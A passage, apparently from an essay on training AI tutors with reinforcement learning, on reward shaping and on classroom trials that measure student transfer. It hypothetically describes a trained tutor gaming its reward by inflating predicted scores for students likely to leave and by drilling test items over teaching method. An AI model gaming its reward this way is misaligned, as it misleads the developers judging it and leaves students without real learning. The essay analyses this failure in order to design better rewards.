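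This guarantee depends on the final reward. If a student leaves before the test and the program drops the last step, the policy keeps the reward it got from inflated predictions. Training would then favor inflating predictions most for students who are likely to leave.

Shaping also can't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. It leaves the best policy unchanged, so if drilling test items earns the highest final reward, a policy trained with shaping will still learn to drill, and may learn to do so sooner. In the earlier example of the ten-session tutor, ten sessions of drill give a score of 40 and ten of method give 30. If the student's predicted score at the start is 10, shaping turns these rewards into 30 and 20. Drill is still ahead by 10 points, even though drilled students transfer almost nothing to new problems.

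### What recent classroom trials have tested

Recent trials of AI tutors have increasingly tested students with unfamiliar questions or later exams, mainly to evaluate finished tutors. The British trial of LearnLM on the Eedi platform tested near transfer with a question from the next topic, which pupils answered without help. It used their answers to evaluate LearnLM under human supervision, not as a reward to train it.

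The Python course trial is the clearest recent success for reinforcement learning, because its gain lasted until the end-of-semester exam. However, an exam in the same course tests fairly near transfer. The Turkish school trial also tested near transfer, but it did not use reinforcement learning on students' results.

Newer trials use broader tests. Eedi's *Launched* announces a 12-week trial with 1,525 pupils at ten British secondary schools, divided among four groups. The outcome measure is a test from Renaissance, an assessment company, so the tutor's developers don't write the questions. *Bridging the Gap* describes a planned trial comparing Eedi's tutoring with ordinary lessons in about 236 classes during the 2026–27 school year. The trial will measure about 5,900 pupils' progress with Renaissance's standardised mathematics test. A standardised test covers more than the exercises in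 any one lesson, but a test at the end of the programme doesn't show how much pupils remember months later.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of Guided Learning, a teaching mode of Google's Gemini assistant, with 1,763 students at 12 schools. A trial of this size can compare a few tutors, but it provides far too few scores to train one from scratch. If it split its students into two equal groups, and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the smallest difference it could reliably detect between two tutors would be about 2 points. The real minimum would be higher, because students at the same school tend to have similar scores. Many single decisions in a lesson probably have much smaller effects than that.

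A developer could instead train several tutors on a faster reward and use later test scores to choose among them. Atkinson's experiment similarly used the memory model to guide each choice of word and a test a week later to compare the four strategies. The later test stays trustworthy only if the developer doesn't keep choosing the highest scorer on it, as with the separate tests proposed for judging schoolteachers' results.
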